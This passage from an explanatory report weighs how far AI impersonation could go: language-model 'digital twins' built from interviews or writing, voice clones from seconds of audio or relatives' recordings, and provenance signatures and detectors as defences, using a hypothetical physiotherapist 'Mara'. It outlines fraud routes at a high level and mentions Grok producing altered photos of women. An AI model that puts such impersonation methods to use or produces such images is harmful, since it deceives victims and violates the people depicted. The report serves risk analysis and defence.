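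The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Park and colleagues found gains on survey questions about politics, religion and family, which the interviews had touched on. Peng and colleagues tested people on new tasks, some of which required decisions. The newer model may also explain part of the difference. When Park and colleagues used only demographic facts, they found the same weakness as Peng's team. A simulation agreed more with a generic simulation (75%) than with the person it was supposed to represent (61%). With interviews and survey answers, it agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

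An impersonator would usually have to start from a person's writing, and the results from writing are weaker. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer of a text would. Most models, with the partial exception of GPT-4, gave answers close to the population average, which keeps the average error low without capturing anything about the individual.

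*Identity from the Outside* points out that matching recorded answers is a narrow test. Even a perfect score would not show that a simulation could hold a conversation with someone who knows the person well, or keep it up for months. A fraudster may not need that much, since a fake Mara who recommends a supplement only has to give an opinion that a physiotherapist might hold.

### If seconds remain enough and quality rises

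Voice cloning will most likely still need a few seconds of audio, but the copies will improve. Lyu forecasts this kind of change, which fits both the steady sample lengths since 2023 and the argument about unseen traits. Future systems would sound better in long, emotional and live conversations, where they are now weakest.

Repeating Jin and colleagues' test of sample length would provide good evidence. If likeness in 2029 still leveled off with samples of about ten seconds, and the clones fooled family members as well as strangers, this path would be the right one. If likeness leveled off at one second, the traits in a short clip would be more informative than they now seem.

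On this path, patients who know Mara could trust their ears less than they can now.

### If other people's material replaces one's own

A model might also need less data from Mara because it already has data from many people like her. In 2020, Tandogan and Sencar described a simple form of this, in which a fraudster collects recordings of many strangers and picks the one who sounds most like the target. The number of strangers needed depends on how distinctive voices are. If a voice carries 13 bits of identifying information, about 8,000 strangers would be enough, and at 43 bits it would take nearly 9 trillion.

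Recordings of relatives could reduce the data a model needs from the person it imitates, because relatives share anatomy and often an accent. Singh and Raj say that siblings and twins need separate analysis, and cite evidence that identical twins raised apart differ measurably in their vowels and intonation. A voice note from Mara's sister might therefore be a fairly good sample of Mara's voice but a poor one of her manner of speaking.

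Group data already works reasonably well for describing a group's opinions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how demographic groups answer surveys without interviewing any individual. On questions the system had not seen, about 4.5% of a group would have had to change their answers to match its prediction, compared with 5.6% to match the national result. These predictions give little information about any one member of the group.

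Companies may hold better substitutes for public posts in the records they already keep, such as loyalty programs and repeated customer surveys, which exist even for people who never post anything. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research has not yet built digital twins from such records.

Researchers could make one clone from Mara's own ten seconds and another from her sister's recordings and Mara's headshot, then play both to her patients. If the second clone fooled them nearly as often as the first, people could no longer protect themselves by limiting what they share. The face experiments suggest that the second clone would fool them much less often today.

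### If verification improves and copies lose value

Lyu expects people to stop judging recordings by eye and ear and to rely instead on provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, has specifications that let a camera or editing program attach a digital signature, computed from the file and a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. A good copy of Mara's voice would be much less useful to an impersonator if patients expected her signature on every video.

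A missing signature doesn't show that a file is fake until most genuine files have one, and ordinary phone calls have none. Detection software is a less certain alternative. Hwang predicted a long stalemate between making fakes and detecting them, and expected fakes from widely shared tools to be the easiest to catch because researchers would have plenty of examples. But in tests by Jin and colleagues, detectors did badly on Qwen3-TTS, a model that anyone can download.

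A falling success rate for scam calls would be evidence for this path. Lyu reports that some large retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. If retailers and banks published figures showing that losses fell while the number of these calls rose, then checks such as call-backs would be working. The FBI's complaint figures can't show this, because few people report a call that didn't fool them.

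Verification would also leave some copies as harmful as before. Everybody could tell where Grok's altered photos of women came from, but this did not help the women.
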